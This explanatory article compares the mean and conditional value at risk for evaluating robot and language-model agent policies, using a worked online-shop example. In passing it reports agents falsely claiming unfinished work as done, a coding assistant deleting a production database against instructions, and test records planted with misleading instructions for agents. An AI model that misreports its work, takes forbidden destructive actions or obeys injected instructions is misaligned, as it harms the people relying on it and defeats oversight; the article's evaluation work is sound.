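# Choosing between the mean and conditional value at risk when comparing policies

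## Policies, scores, shifted conditions and the cost of failure

The mean and conditional value at risk (CVaR) both summarise how a system performed over many test runs. The mean averages all the runs, while CVaR averages only the worst ones, such as the worst 5%. CVaR comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall. Researchers who test robots and language-model agents have adopted it because their systems can also do well nearly all the time and very badly once in a while. If the mean favours one system and CVaR favours another, an evaluator has to know which measure fits the decision.

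### Policies, runs and losses

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. A robot's policy turns camera images into movements. A language-model agent is a language model that can call software tools, and its policy turns a request and the results of earlier tool calls into the next call or reply. The term covers the prompt and tools as well as the model. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend that developers retest the affected parts after any change of prompt, model or tool, since evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold.

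An online shop might use such an agent to answer its customers. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and delete customer records. τ-bench, an established test for agents, simulates this kind of work. In the test, the agent talks with a simulated customer and changes database entries, for instance to pay a refund or cancel a booking.

A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the customer's first message to the last database entry. In reinforcement learning, the training of policies by trial and error, a run is called an "episode" or "rollout". Runs of the same policy differ even on the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each of 15 models five times on every task, with adjustable randomness set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Agents that could solve a task still often failed it on another try. Each policy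 therefore produces a spread of outcomes, which a metric reduces to one number.

Each run produces a number, called a score if higher is better and a loss if higher is worse. In *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics*, Paiola, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) have a robot push a block towards a goal area, and they score the run by the fraction of the area that the block covers. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give a simulated robot a penalty at every step in which it breaks a safety rule, such as a speed limit, and add up the penalties to get the loss of the run.

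The formulas use losses, which are scores with the sign changed. A score of 0.94 becomes a loss of −0.94, and the worst runs have the largest losses. Adding 1 to every loss gives a perfect run a loss of zero and changes −0.94 to 0.06. This doesn't affect comparisons by the mean or by CVaR, because the constant is the same for every run of every policy.

### Why evaluators change the conditions

Developers build and tune a policy under one set of conditions, but people use it under others. For example, operators migrate databases, suppliers change their data formats, and customers phrase things in ways nobody planned for. A shifted condition is a test setting that differs in a stated way from the one the developers built or tuned the policy for. If the evaluator cannot say what changed, nobody can tell what caused a drop in the score.

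Rabanser and colleagues tested three kinds of shift. They reworded the instructions, using five paraphrases of each task, so that "cancel my subscription" might become "end my plan". They made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also changed the agent's environment without changing its meaning, for example by renaming a field or writing the date 2025-01-15 as Jan 15, 2025. The tool faults and format changes barely affected most models. The models differed mainly in how well they handled rewording, although one might expect the other shifts to matter more.

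Harsher surroundings give very different results. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) added up to four hazards to each of 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps, without changing the instruction or the correct end state. For example, someone other than the user asks for a change to the task, or a record contains an instruction meant to mislead the agent. With all the hazards in place, the average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. The strongest models lost the most, with Claude Fable 5.1 falling from 96.6% to 56.0%. How robust a policy looks therefore depends heavily on which shifts the evaluator chose, so a score under shifted conditions means little unless those shifts are listed.

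One of the four hazards is a tool error that does not show whether the agent's write to an app took effect. If it did, and the agent retries without checking, the action happens twice, which for the shop's agent could mean a second refund. Lia and Roy Dipta also found that the share of runs in which an agent reported unfinished work as done, or claimed an action it had never taken, rose from 27.4% to 61.4%. A colleague can fix a failure the same afternoon if the agent admits it, but a failure reported as a success may stay in the books for months. Shifted conditions can make failures more harmful as well as more frequent, and a pass rate measures only their frequency.

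### What a failure costs

Severity is how bad a failure is when it happens. Pan and colleagues write risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and two policies can differ in either factor.

In the simplest case, the failure cost is uniform, meaning that every failure costs about the same. For example, if the shop's agent may only answer questions about opening hours and delivery times, an employee has to answer the customer after each failure.

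Once the agent can issue refunds, the cost of an error varies, from a refund that is five dollars short to one that is five hundred dollars too generous. Rabanser and colleagues grade violations of an agent's rules as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and weight each run by its worst violation. A high violation therefore counts four times as much as a low one, which may be about right for refunds.

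It is far too narrow for an agent that can also delete records. Nearly all of such an agent's failures do little harm, but a few are catastrophic, meaning that they do many times as much harm as an ordinary failure or cannot be undone. Pan and colleagues consider this pattern common among agents. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Aviation has dealt with such failures for decades. Its certification rules sort hazards into minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic and set a separate target probability for each class. The target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours.

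A pass/fail score wipes out the difference between these patterns. Suppose three agents each fail in 100 of 1,000 runs, with invented costs as follows:

| Cost structure | What the 100 failures cost | Total cost | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 at 1 each | 100 | 90% |
| Graded | 60 at 1, 30 at 3, 10 at 10 | 250 | 90% |
| Mostly cheap, one catastrophe | 99 at 1, one at 1,000 | 1,099 | 90% |

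The third agent does eleven times as much damage as the first but gets the same score. Rabanser and colleagues make this point with two imaginary file-managing agents, both correct on 80% of tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted shared documents and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to reconstruct.

No statistic can recover the severity of a failure if the score doesn't record it. If every failure is recorded as a 1, CVaR averages only ones and zeros, as the mean does, and can't distinguish a catastrophe from a minor failure any better. Applying a pass mark to a finely graded score also discards this detail. Paiola and colleagues count a pushing run as a success when the block covers more than 95% of the goal, so a run that ends at 94% and a run that never touches the block are both failures. For this reason, they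 also report the coverage.

An agent can also pass a task while violating procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports customer-service agents' success rates both as the original test counts them and with procedure violations taken into account. On retail tasks, GPT-5 fell from 0.79 to 0.58, Mistral from 0.68 to 0.16, and Kimi-K2 from 0.61 to 0.27, so Kimi-K2 overtook Mistral. The agents' behavior was the same under both measures. Changing the definition of failure was enough to produce a ranking reversal, in which one metric ranks the first policy higher and another ranks the second higher.

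### Two policies for the shop

Suppose the shop has two candidate policies for its agent and has tested both under the same shifted conditions. A successful run costs nothing. Policy A fails fairly often at a low cost per failure, while policy B fails rarely but at a high cost.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that fail | 10% | 0.4% |
| Cost of each failure | 1 | 20 |
| Failures to expect in 1,000 runs | 100 | 4 |
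| Pass rate | 90% | 99.6% |

A cost of 1 might stand for the ten minutes an employee needs to correct a wrong refund. A cost of 20 would then be the three hours and twenty minutes needed to rebuild a customer record that the agent wrongly deleted. B has a much higher pass rate, but the pass rate doesn't account for these costs.

The mean is the total loss across all runs divided by the number of runs. Each failure is counted at its real cost, so the mean is what the shop will pay per request in the long run. Many small losses count the same as a few large ones with the same sum, so twenty wrong refunds count exactly as much as one deleted record.

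For CVaR, the evaluator sorts the runs from worst to best and averages only a fixed share of them, starting with the worst. This share is the tail level, α. At α = 5%, the evaluator keeps 50 runs out of 1,000. With policy A, all 50 are wrong refunds, and another 50 wrong refunds are left out. With policy B, the 50 worst runs consist of four deleted records and 46 runs in which nothing went wrong. This CVaR measures how bad things are on average in the worst twentieth of cases, while the mean covers all cases. At this tail level, the two metrics rank A and B in opposite order.

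The metrics can differ widely even for a single policy. Tetteh and Fleming describe a robot that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within their budget of 25 per run, but the average over its worst tenth of runs is 100, four times the budget.

### How papers write CVaR

CVaR notation is easy to misread because CVaR 95 and CVaR 0.05 can both mean the worst 5% of runs. Some authors put the size of the tail in the subscript, as Tetteh and Fleming do, so their CVaR 0.1 covers the highest-cost 10% of runs. Others use the percentile where the tail begins, counted from the smallest value up, so CVaR 95 of a loss covers the largest 5%. Paiola and colleagues always count from the smallest value. Their CVaR 10 of a final score averages the lowest 10% of scores, and their CVaR 90 of a loss of progress averages the largest 10% of losses,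 so both describe the worst tenth of runs.

*How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) also counts the CVaR level up from the smallest losses, but as a fraction. At level δ, CVaR is the average of the worst 1 − δ of the losses, so δ = 0 gives the mean. CVaR 0.05 is therefore the average of the worst 95% of losses, which is very nearly the mean, but a reader used to Tetteh and Fleming's notation would take it for the average of the worst 5%.

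The term "confidence level" is also ambiguous. In statistics it is usually a high number such as 95%, but Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, use it for the tail share, so a smaller value means more caution. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey, also uses the term and explains "5% CVaR" as the average over the worst 5% of scenarios.

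The sign convention determines whether CVaR averages the lowest or the highest values. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) work with returns, which are scores, so their CVaR averages the lowest values and a higher result is better. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) also uses the low end and notes that replacing X with −X converts one convention into the other without changing the mathematics.

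| Written as | Number in the subscript | Applied to | Runs in the average | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR 0.05 | tail share | loss | largest 5% | lower |
| CVaR 95 or CVaR 0.95 | start of the tail | loss | largest 5% | lower |
| CVaR 5 or CVaR 0.05 | tail share or end of the tail | score | smallest 5% | higher |

All three rows describe the same runs. Here, CVaR at 5% is the average loss over the worst 5% of runs, so lower is better.

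## The mean score under shifted conditions

To calculate a policy's mean shifted score, the evaluator averages its runs within each shifted condition and then combines these averages, giving each condition a weight. With k conditions, average scores m₁ to mₖ and weights w₁ to wₖ, the formula is

mean shifted score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. If each m is an average loss, the same formula gives the mean shifted loss, and lower is better.

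Suppose the shop expects 60% of its unusual requests to have odd wording, 30% to run into a tool fault and 10% to meet a changed data format. The failure rates of its two policies might break down like this:

| Shifted condition | Weight | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd wording | 0.6 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Tool fault | 0.3 | 14% | 0.5% |
| Changed data format | 0.1 | 10% | 1.3% |
| Weighted mean | | 10% | 0.4% |

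For A, the sum is 0.6 × 8% + 0.3 × 14% + 0.1 × 10% = 10%.

A policy's score under normal conditions is a poor substitute for its mean score under shifted conditions. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven robot policies on 40 simulated tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance, such as blurred images and delayed commands, for a total of 93,800 runs. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of undisturbed runs, but in 57.4% and 49.7% of disturbed runs, respectively.

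### From failure rate to cost

If every failure has a loss of c and every success has a loss of 0, a policy that fails with probability p has a mean loss of c·p. Ranking policies by mean loss is then the same as ranking them by failure rate. This also holds across several conditions, because the weighted mean loss is c times the weighted failure rate. If the shop's agent could only answer questions about opening hours, the pass rates of 90% and 99.6% would be enough to choose B.

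When costs differ, the evaluator calculates a severity-weighted mean by multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by its cost and adding up the products. Each of the shop's policies has only one kind of failure:

- Policy A: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 per request
- Policy B: 0.004 × 20 = 0.08 per request

On average, A loses one minute of working time per request and B loses 48 seconds. B is still better, but by much less than the pass rates suggest. It fails 25 times less often than A but loses only 20% less time. The result also depends on the estimated loss of 20 for a deleted record. If that loss were 25, or four hours and ten minutes of work, the two policies would tie, and above that A would be better.

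### Where the weights come from

The shop's weights are forecasts of how often each condition will occur. With such weights, the mean estimates average performance in actual use, which is usually what the buyer wants to know. A shop that keeps records of past requests can count how often each condition occurred, but there may be no such records for a new agent. Reliability engineers call the distribution of demands on a system its operational profile. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents have no fixed operational profile, since they may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance.

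Many benchmarks therefore use equal weights. The mean then depends on how the designers divided up the conditions, even though equal weights look neutral. Chen and colleagues weight their 22 disturbances equally. Ten of these affect the camera image and two affect the objects around the robot, so vision makes up 45% of the score and the surroundings 9%. They describe the result as a summary of one specified mixture of disturbances, and point out that a robot with frequent communication delays may need a different mixture.

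Weights can also arise without anyone choosing them. If an evaluator pools all runs into one average, each condition counts in proportion to its number of runs. *RoboSeed* (2026), an evaluation of robot policies, distinguishes this "micro-average" from the "macro-average", which gives every task the same weight. Suppose a policy succeeds in 81 of 90 runs with odd wording and 1 of 10 runs with a tool fault. The pooled success rate is 82%, but the average of the two conditions' rates is 50%.

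Changing the weights on the conditions can change which policy has the lower mean loss. Multiplying the shop's failure rates by their costs gives mean losses of 0.08, 0.14 and 0.10 for A in the three conditions, and 0.04, 0.10 and 0.26 for B. Under the shop's forecast, B has the lower overall mean, at 0.08 compared with 0.10 for A. Under equal weights, A's mean is 0.107 and B's is 0.133. The ranking changes because B does badly when data formats change, and equal weighting more than triples that condition's weight.

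Published comparisons can be just as sensitive to the weights. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports how often several robot policies succeed at two-armed tasks under seven kinds of shift. With equal weights, LingBot-VA averages 71.6% and MOTUS 69.2%. But when the robot starts in an unfamiliar pose, MOTUS succeeds in 85.0% of runs and LingBot-VA in 36.2%. This shift counts for 14.3% of the equally weighted score. If it counted for more than 18.3% and the other six shifts shared the rest equally, MOTUS would lead.

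The mean also depends on which conditions it includes. For five of the six policies with complete results, the published total matches a plain average of the seven shifts and the unshifted tasks. For the sixth, Fast-WAM, it matches the average of the seven shifts alone. This gives Fast-WAM 72.7%, behind LingBot-VA's 74.2%. Including the unshifted tasks would raise Fast-WAM's score to 75.0% and put it ahead of LingBot-VA.

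If one policy is better than another in every condition, no set of weights can reverse their ranking, because the gap between their means is the weighted sum of the gaps in the individual conditions. Otherwise, the evaluator can recompute the ranking under many different weights. If it stays stable, the exact weights matter less. *HandWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how scenes with hands will develop, tested 88,913 combinations of weights on its six scoring categories. The overall leader kept its place and no model moved by more than three ranks. On the simulated tasks alone, though, removing one category changed the leader. In *StoreBench* (2026), where agents run an online store, doubling the weight of reliability from 0.2 to 0.4 left the top four in order and swapped two models just below them.

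Weights are of little use unless both policies are tested under the same conditions. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, had two policies fold a shirt from five starting arrangements, five times each. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements, so the whole difference came from the other two, where one policy succeeded in three of ten runs and the other in five. If the testers had given one policy mostly easy starts and the other mostly hard ones, the starts would have determined the result.

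### Robustness and safety scores for 15 agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked through 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

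The robustness score is the unweighted mean of three ratios, one each for tool faults, format changes and rewording. Each ratio is an agent's accuracy under the shifted condition divided by its accuracy under normal conditions. An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 72% after rewording gets 0.90 for rewording. Each ratio is capped at 1, so a lucky improvement under one shift can't make up for a loss under another.

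Rewording reduced accuracy much more on GAIA than on τ-bench, where most of the leading models lost little. The researchers suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to the same few valid tool calls, while a reworded research question can lead an agent to run a different search.

The high scores for tool faults are limited evidence that an agent handles faults well, because it rarely sees one. A fault occurs in 20% of tool calls, but in the researchers' pseudocode the software around the tool retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent therefore sees an error in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. The designers also chose the mix of faults, in which timeouts make up 30% and truncated, malformed and empty replies together make up 10%. An agent that copes with timeouts but trusts an empty reply would lose very little of its score.

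The overall reliability score averages robustness, consistency (whether repeated runs agree), and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results). It rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

The safety score is a severity-weighted mean subtracted from 1:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation)

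GPT-4o checks the record of each run for violations. On τ-bench, the newest leading models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because they regard violations as a "tail phenomenon". An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well if safety were averaged with other qualities. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so that better accuracy or consistency cannot compensate for more harm. A probability ceiling, which caps the probability of failures of a given severity, follows the same principle.

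Their objection also applies to the safety score itself, which is an average over runs. Even if every catastrophe gets the highest severity weight, the agent in their example scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Reporting this number separately prevents other qualities from offsetting it, but 0.99 still looks excellent.

The narrow range of severity weights (0.25, 0.5 and 1) makes this worse. The language model rates each error from 0 to 10, and the researchers sort the ratings into three levels. Under the instructions, problems such as exposed personal data get ratings of 6 to 8, which fall in the middle level. A leak of customer data therefore counts half as much as a destroyed database.

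Suppose the language model grades the shop's wrong refunds as low and its deleted records as high:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a violation | 10% | 0.4% |
| Severity weight | 0.25 | 1 |
| Safety score | 0.975 | 0.996 |
| Mean loss if a deleted record costs 20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Mean loss if a deleted record costs 1,000 | 0.10 | 4.00 |

In the last row, the shop loses 40 times as much under B as under A, but B still has the better safety score. Recording losses in hours or money avoids this problem, if somebody can estimate them.

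### Information lost in the mean

Even with sensible weights and realistic costs, a policy can fail almost completely in one condition with little effect on its mean score. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a condition with a weight of 5% can lower the mean by at most five points. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the policy OpenVLA-OFT kept 52.6% of its normal success rate across all disturbances. It kept 0.4% when irrelevant clauses were added to the instruction, and about 65% under the other language disturbances. If it had done as well with the added clauses, its overall figure would have risen by only three points.

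The winning policy in *ΔWAM*'s two-armed tasks scores 79.3% in total but succeeds in only 19.1% of runs when the camera position changes. A workshop where the camera often gets moved should choose a different policy. In *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the robot policy π0 succeeded in 94.2% of normal runs, 79.6% of runs with changed lighting and 6.6% of runs with a changed starting pose. Listing the success rate for each condition next to the mean makes such drops easy to spot.

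A policy can also score well under a shifted condition for the wrong reason. Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instructions did relatively little harm to most of the robot policies they tested. They then gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and it did about as well as before on one set of tasks. When they changed the object named in the instruction, its success rate fell almost to zero, and in the runs they examined, the policies tended to carry on with the original task. OpenVLA-OFT had coped with the rewording largely because it was ignoring the instructions.

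The ratio of shifted to normal performance doesn't show how well a policy performed under normal conditions. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on office tasks from banking, consulting and law, then tested them again with information removed, added or falsified. Kimi-K3 was the most robust model on these tasks, with a loss of 2.5%, from 40.0 to 39.0. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7% but still scored 80.6, about twice as much as Kimi-K3. Few employers would prefer Kimi-K3. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the normal and shifted success rates along with the ratio.

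Opposite changes in individual runs can also cancel out in the mean. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a test of household robots, pairs each shifted run with a normal run of the same task. The drop in the success rate is the number of pairs that go from success to failure minus the number that go from failure to success, divided by the total number of pairs. If 30 of 200 pairs go from success to failure and 25 from failure to success, the success rate drops by only 2.5 percentage points, although the shift changed the outcome of 55 runs.

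The mean also doesn't show how much losses vary. The shop's policies have similar mean losses, but the standard deviation is 0.30 for A and 1.26 for B. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, raised this problem for reinforcement learning, where researchers usually report the expected return (the mean total score of a run). They imagine a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest. Its owner would probably prefer a robot that cooks a decent breakfast every day, even though the two have the same expected return.

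The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty for spread from the mean. The penalty is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the runs from the median run, multiplied by a factor that the evaluator chooses. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot started each run from a slightly different position. Policies trained with SAC, a standard learning algorithm, had a mean score of 7,269, against 5,306 for policies trained with evolution strategies, which learn by trying out random variations of a policy. With a penalty factor of 2,000, evolution strategies scored 4,627 and SAC scored 3,646. The ranking reverses only with a very large factor, above roughly 1,400, because the median absolute deviation was only 1.7 for SAC and 0.3 for evolution strategies.

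The median absolute deviation is also poor at detecting rare failures. If the breakfast robot's good mornings, which make up 85% of its runs, all score the same, that score is the median. The median distance from it is then zero, so the burnt eggs incur no penalty. Flageat and colleagues chose this measure because outliers hardly affect it, but burnt eggs and deleted records are outliers. Both of the shop's policies also have a median absolute deviation of zero, since most of their runs cost nothing.

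## Conditional value at risk: definition, calculation and choice of tail level

CVaR depends on the costliest runs, which the median absolute deviation ignores. Its definition starts from value at risk (VaR), the loss that marks the edge of the worst α of runs. If L is the loss of a run and P stands for probability,

VaR = the smallest number z for which P(L > z) ≤ α

At α = 5%, the shop's policy A has a VaR of 1, because 10% of its runs lose more than 0, which is over the 5% limit, and none lose more than 1. Policy B has a VaR of 0, because only 0.4% of its runs lose anything.

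Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of runs, here 50 out of 1,000. It is 1 for policy A and (4 × 20)/50 = 1.6 for policy B.

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) defines CVaR equivalently as the average of VaR over all tail levels from 0 to α. B's VaR is 20 at levels below 0.4% and 0 at all others. Its average from 0 to 5% is (0.4 × 20 + 4.6 × 0)/5 = 1.6, as before.

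### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, presented a technique that calculates VaR and minimizes CVaR in one step. It rests on this formula:

CVaR = min over t of [ t + (1/α) × E[max(L − t, 0)] ]

Here t is a trial cutoff. The term max(L − t, 0) is the amount by which a run's loss exceeds the cutoff, or zero if it doesn't. E is the average over all runs, and dividing by α spreads the total excess over the tail runs alone. The last step is to pick the t that makes the whole expression smallest. For the shop's policies at α = 5%, some trial cutoffs give these values:

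| Trial cutoff t | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.44 |

For each policy, the smallest value over t is the CVaR, and the t that produces it is the VaR. Raising t by a small step increases the first term by that step and reduces the second by the step times P(L > t)/α. The total therefore falls while more than a fraction α of the runs lose more than t and rises once fewer do, so the minimum is at the edge of the worst α of runs.

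An evaluator who already has a list of losses can calculate CVaR by sorting it. The formula is more useful to someone searching for a policy with a low CVaR, because a computer can adjust the policy and t together without knowing the VaR beforehand. Such a search also keeps VaR low, as Rockafellar and Uryasev point out, because the average loss in the tail can't be smaller than the loss at its edge.

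### When the cutoff falls among equal outcomes

Many descriptions of CVaR call it the average of all losses beyond VaR. That is accurate for losses that vary continuously, but test scores often take only a few values. Suppose a policy scores 0 in 4% of its runs, 0.5 in 8% and 1 in 88%, and the evaluator wants the average of the worst 10%. All the zeros belong in the tail, and they fill 4 of the 10 percentage points. The other 6 have to come from the runs that scored 0.5, which make up 8 points. The average is

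(0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.5) / 0.10 = 0.3

Averaging every run that scored 0.5 or less gives 0.33 and covers 12% of the runs. Averaging only the runs below 0.5 gives 0 and covers 4%. *Welfare at Risk* (Lambros and Melo, 2025, revised 2026), a paper on how the gains and losses from economic policies spread across people, calls CVaR the "superquantile" and cites the general rule that the correct value lies between these two averages. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) states that CVaR is in general a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it. In this example, the cutoff score of 0.5 gets a weight of 60% and the zeros get 40%.

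The error can be far larger than 0.03. Policy B's VaR is 0 and none of its runs has a loss below 0, so averaging all losses at or above VaR gives the mean, 0.08. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR gives 20, the loss from a single deleted record. The correct CVaR is 1.6. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended their method to such cases because they arise whenever the data come from a finite sample or a list of scenarios, as test runs do.

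### Risk as a deposit

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, 1999) set out properties that any sensible measure of financial risk should have. Majumdar and Pavone applied the approach to robots. They imagine a government agency that certifies robots and, before a robot goes into service, requires its owner to deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can pay for whatever goes wrong. The robot's risk is the size of this deposit. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the mean cost, and a very cautious one would ask for the worst possible cost. This interpretation requires costs to be measured in money, or at least in some real unit such as the shop's working time.

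Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms for the deposit:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If one robot costs at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its deposit is at least as large |
| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no larger a deposit than the two separately |
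| Comonotone additivity | If two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals the sum of the separate ones |
| Law invariance | Robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit |

A coherent risk measure satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. Positive homogeneity means that the choice of currency makes no difference. Subadditivity means that the combined risk of two robots is at most the sum of their separate risks, since one may do well when the other does badly. Comonotone additivity means that the combined risk equals that sum when the robots' losses always rise and fall together, because diversification then gives no benefit.

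The shop's agent shows how large the effect of subadditivity can be. At α = 5%, the deposit for policy B is 1.6 per request, or 1,600 for 1,000 separate deposits. If failures occur independently, however, the CVaR of the total loss over 1,000 requests is only about 170, because even a bad month has only eight or nine deleted records. For policy A, the corresponding figures are 1,000 and about 120. Reading CVaR as a deposit also makes more sense for a total like this than for a single request, where 1.6 is more than B needs in 996 cases out of 1,000 and far too little in the other four. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a run is one request, one day or one month, because the worst 5% of requests are not the same as the worst 5% of months.

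The axioms rule out some common ways of penalizing spread. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. One has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller does better under one disturbance and equally well under the other three. But its costs have a larger variance, so their mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second. A robot that minimized this sum would choose the worse controller, which violates monotonicity.

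The mean, CVaR and the worst-case cost all satisfy the six conditions, so the conditions do not settle the choice between the mean and CVaR. The measures that satisfy all six are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail levels, including the mean, which is the CVaR at α = 100%. The list leaves out the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which the mean satisfies and CVaR doesn't. Under this axiom, roughly, mixing the same third gamble into two options should not change which is better.

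Majumdar and Pavone doubt that the two axioms about combining costs always apply. A humanoid robot might incur one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target. It can't do the two tasks separately, so the sum of two separate deposits has no clear meaning. They also show that CVaR can be inconsistent over time. In their example, a plan's CVaR is unacceptable at the start but acceptable in every situation that can follow the first step. This matters more to a robot that keeps revising its plan than to an evaluator who scores finished runs.

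### Why VaR falls short

VaR satisfies five of the axioms but violates subadditivity. On a single request, policy B has a VaR of 0 at α = 5%, so 13 requests would need a total deposit of 0 if the shop assessed them one by one. But if failures are independent, the probability of at least one deleted record in 13 requests is 1 − 0.996¹³ = 5.1%, so the VaR of the total is 20, which is more than the sum of the separate VaRs.

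VaR also takes no account of how bad the worst cases are. Majumdar and Pavone give this example:

| Probability | Cost of the first option | Cost of the second option |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.99 |
| 20% | 3 | 10,000,000,000 |

At α = 30%, VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so the second looks better by VaR. But its CVaR is nearly 6.7 billion, compared with about 2.67 for the first. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in the shop example, where B's VaR at 5% would still be 0 if a deleted record cost 20,000 instead of 20.

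Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves a result that explains why VaR does not depend on how large the losses in the tail are. VaR is the smallest worst-case loss that can remain after discarding cases with a total probability of up to α. CVaR is the average loss over the worst α of cases, which VaR allows one to discard.

VaR is adequate for yes-or-no events. Requiring B's VaR at 5% to be zero or less is the same as requiring that no more than 5% of its runs incur a loss. Engineers often set such limits on the probability of a collision. These limits don't account for severity when some collisions are much worse than others.

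Bank regulators relied on VaR for years before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In 2012 the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors from major economies, proposed replacing it with CVaR, under the name expected shortfall. The committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) listed VaR's faults, including that it failed to capture tail risk and gave banks an incentive to take on more of it. For example, a trade that nearly always earns a small fee but loses a huge sum once in 200 times doesn't raise a bank's VaR at 1%. The Basel Committee (2016) then included expected shortfall in the revised standard for market risk.

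The Basel Committee kept VaR for the risk that a borrower defaults, measured at the 99.9th percentile over one year. Defaults are rare events with large losses, so the Committee did not reject VaR for every kind of risk when it adopted CVaR for one.

### CVaR as a worst-case mean

CVaR can also be read as a mean under changed conditions. Suppose someone wants to make a policy look as bad as possible and may change how often each kind of run occurs, but may not multiply any run's probability by more than 1/α. The highest mean loss this person can produce is the CVaR. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025, revised 2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the formula. For runs with losses L₁ to Lₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

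CVaR = max over q of [ q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₙLₙ ]

where the new probabilities q sum to 1 and each lies between 0 and p/α.

At α = 5%, a probability can be raised by at most a factor of 20. For policy B, the worst change raises the share of deleted records from 0.4% to 8%, and the mean loss becomes 0.08 × 20 = 1.6. For policy A, the worst change raises wrong refunds from 10% to 100%, a factor of ten, and the mean loss becomes 1, which is the most any run of A can lose. Majumdar and Pavone note that every coherent risk measure can be written this way, as the mean loss under the worst probability distribution in some set. The measures differ in which distributions the set contains.

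CVaR therefore gives an upper bound on mean loss under some shifts. In the shop's forecast, 10% of unusual requests involve a changed data format. If all of them did, changed formats would be ten times as common, which is within the limit. B's mean loss would then be 0.26, well below the bound of 1.6. The bound is loose here because it also covers much worse shifts, in which only the requests that B gets wrong become more common.

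The CVaR guarantee no longer holds if failures become more than 20 times as common. If B deleted a record in 10% of runs, 25 times as often as in the tests, its mean loss would be 2. The guarantee also doesn't cover failures that never occurred in testing, since 20 times zero is zero, or an increase in the loss from each failure. An agent that gains access to the payroll system may make new kinds of errors, which a CVaR calculated from the old tests doesn't account for.

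Even within the limit, the guarantee applies to the mean after the shift, not the CVaR. If B deleted records five times as often, in 2% of runs, its mean loss would be 0.40, well below 1.6, but its CVaR at 5% would rise to 8.

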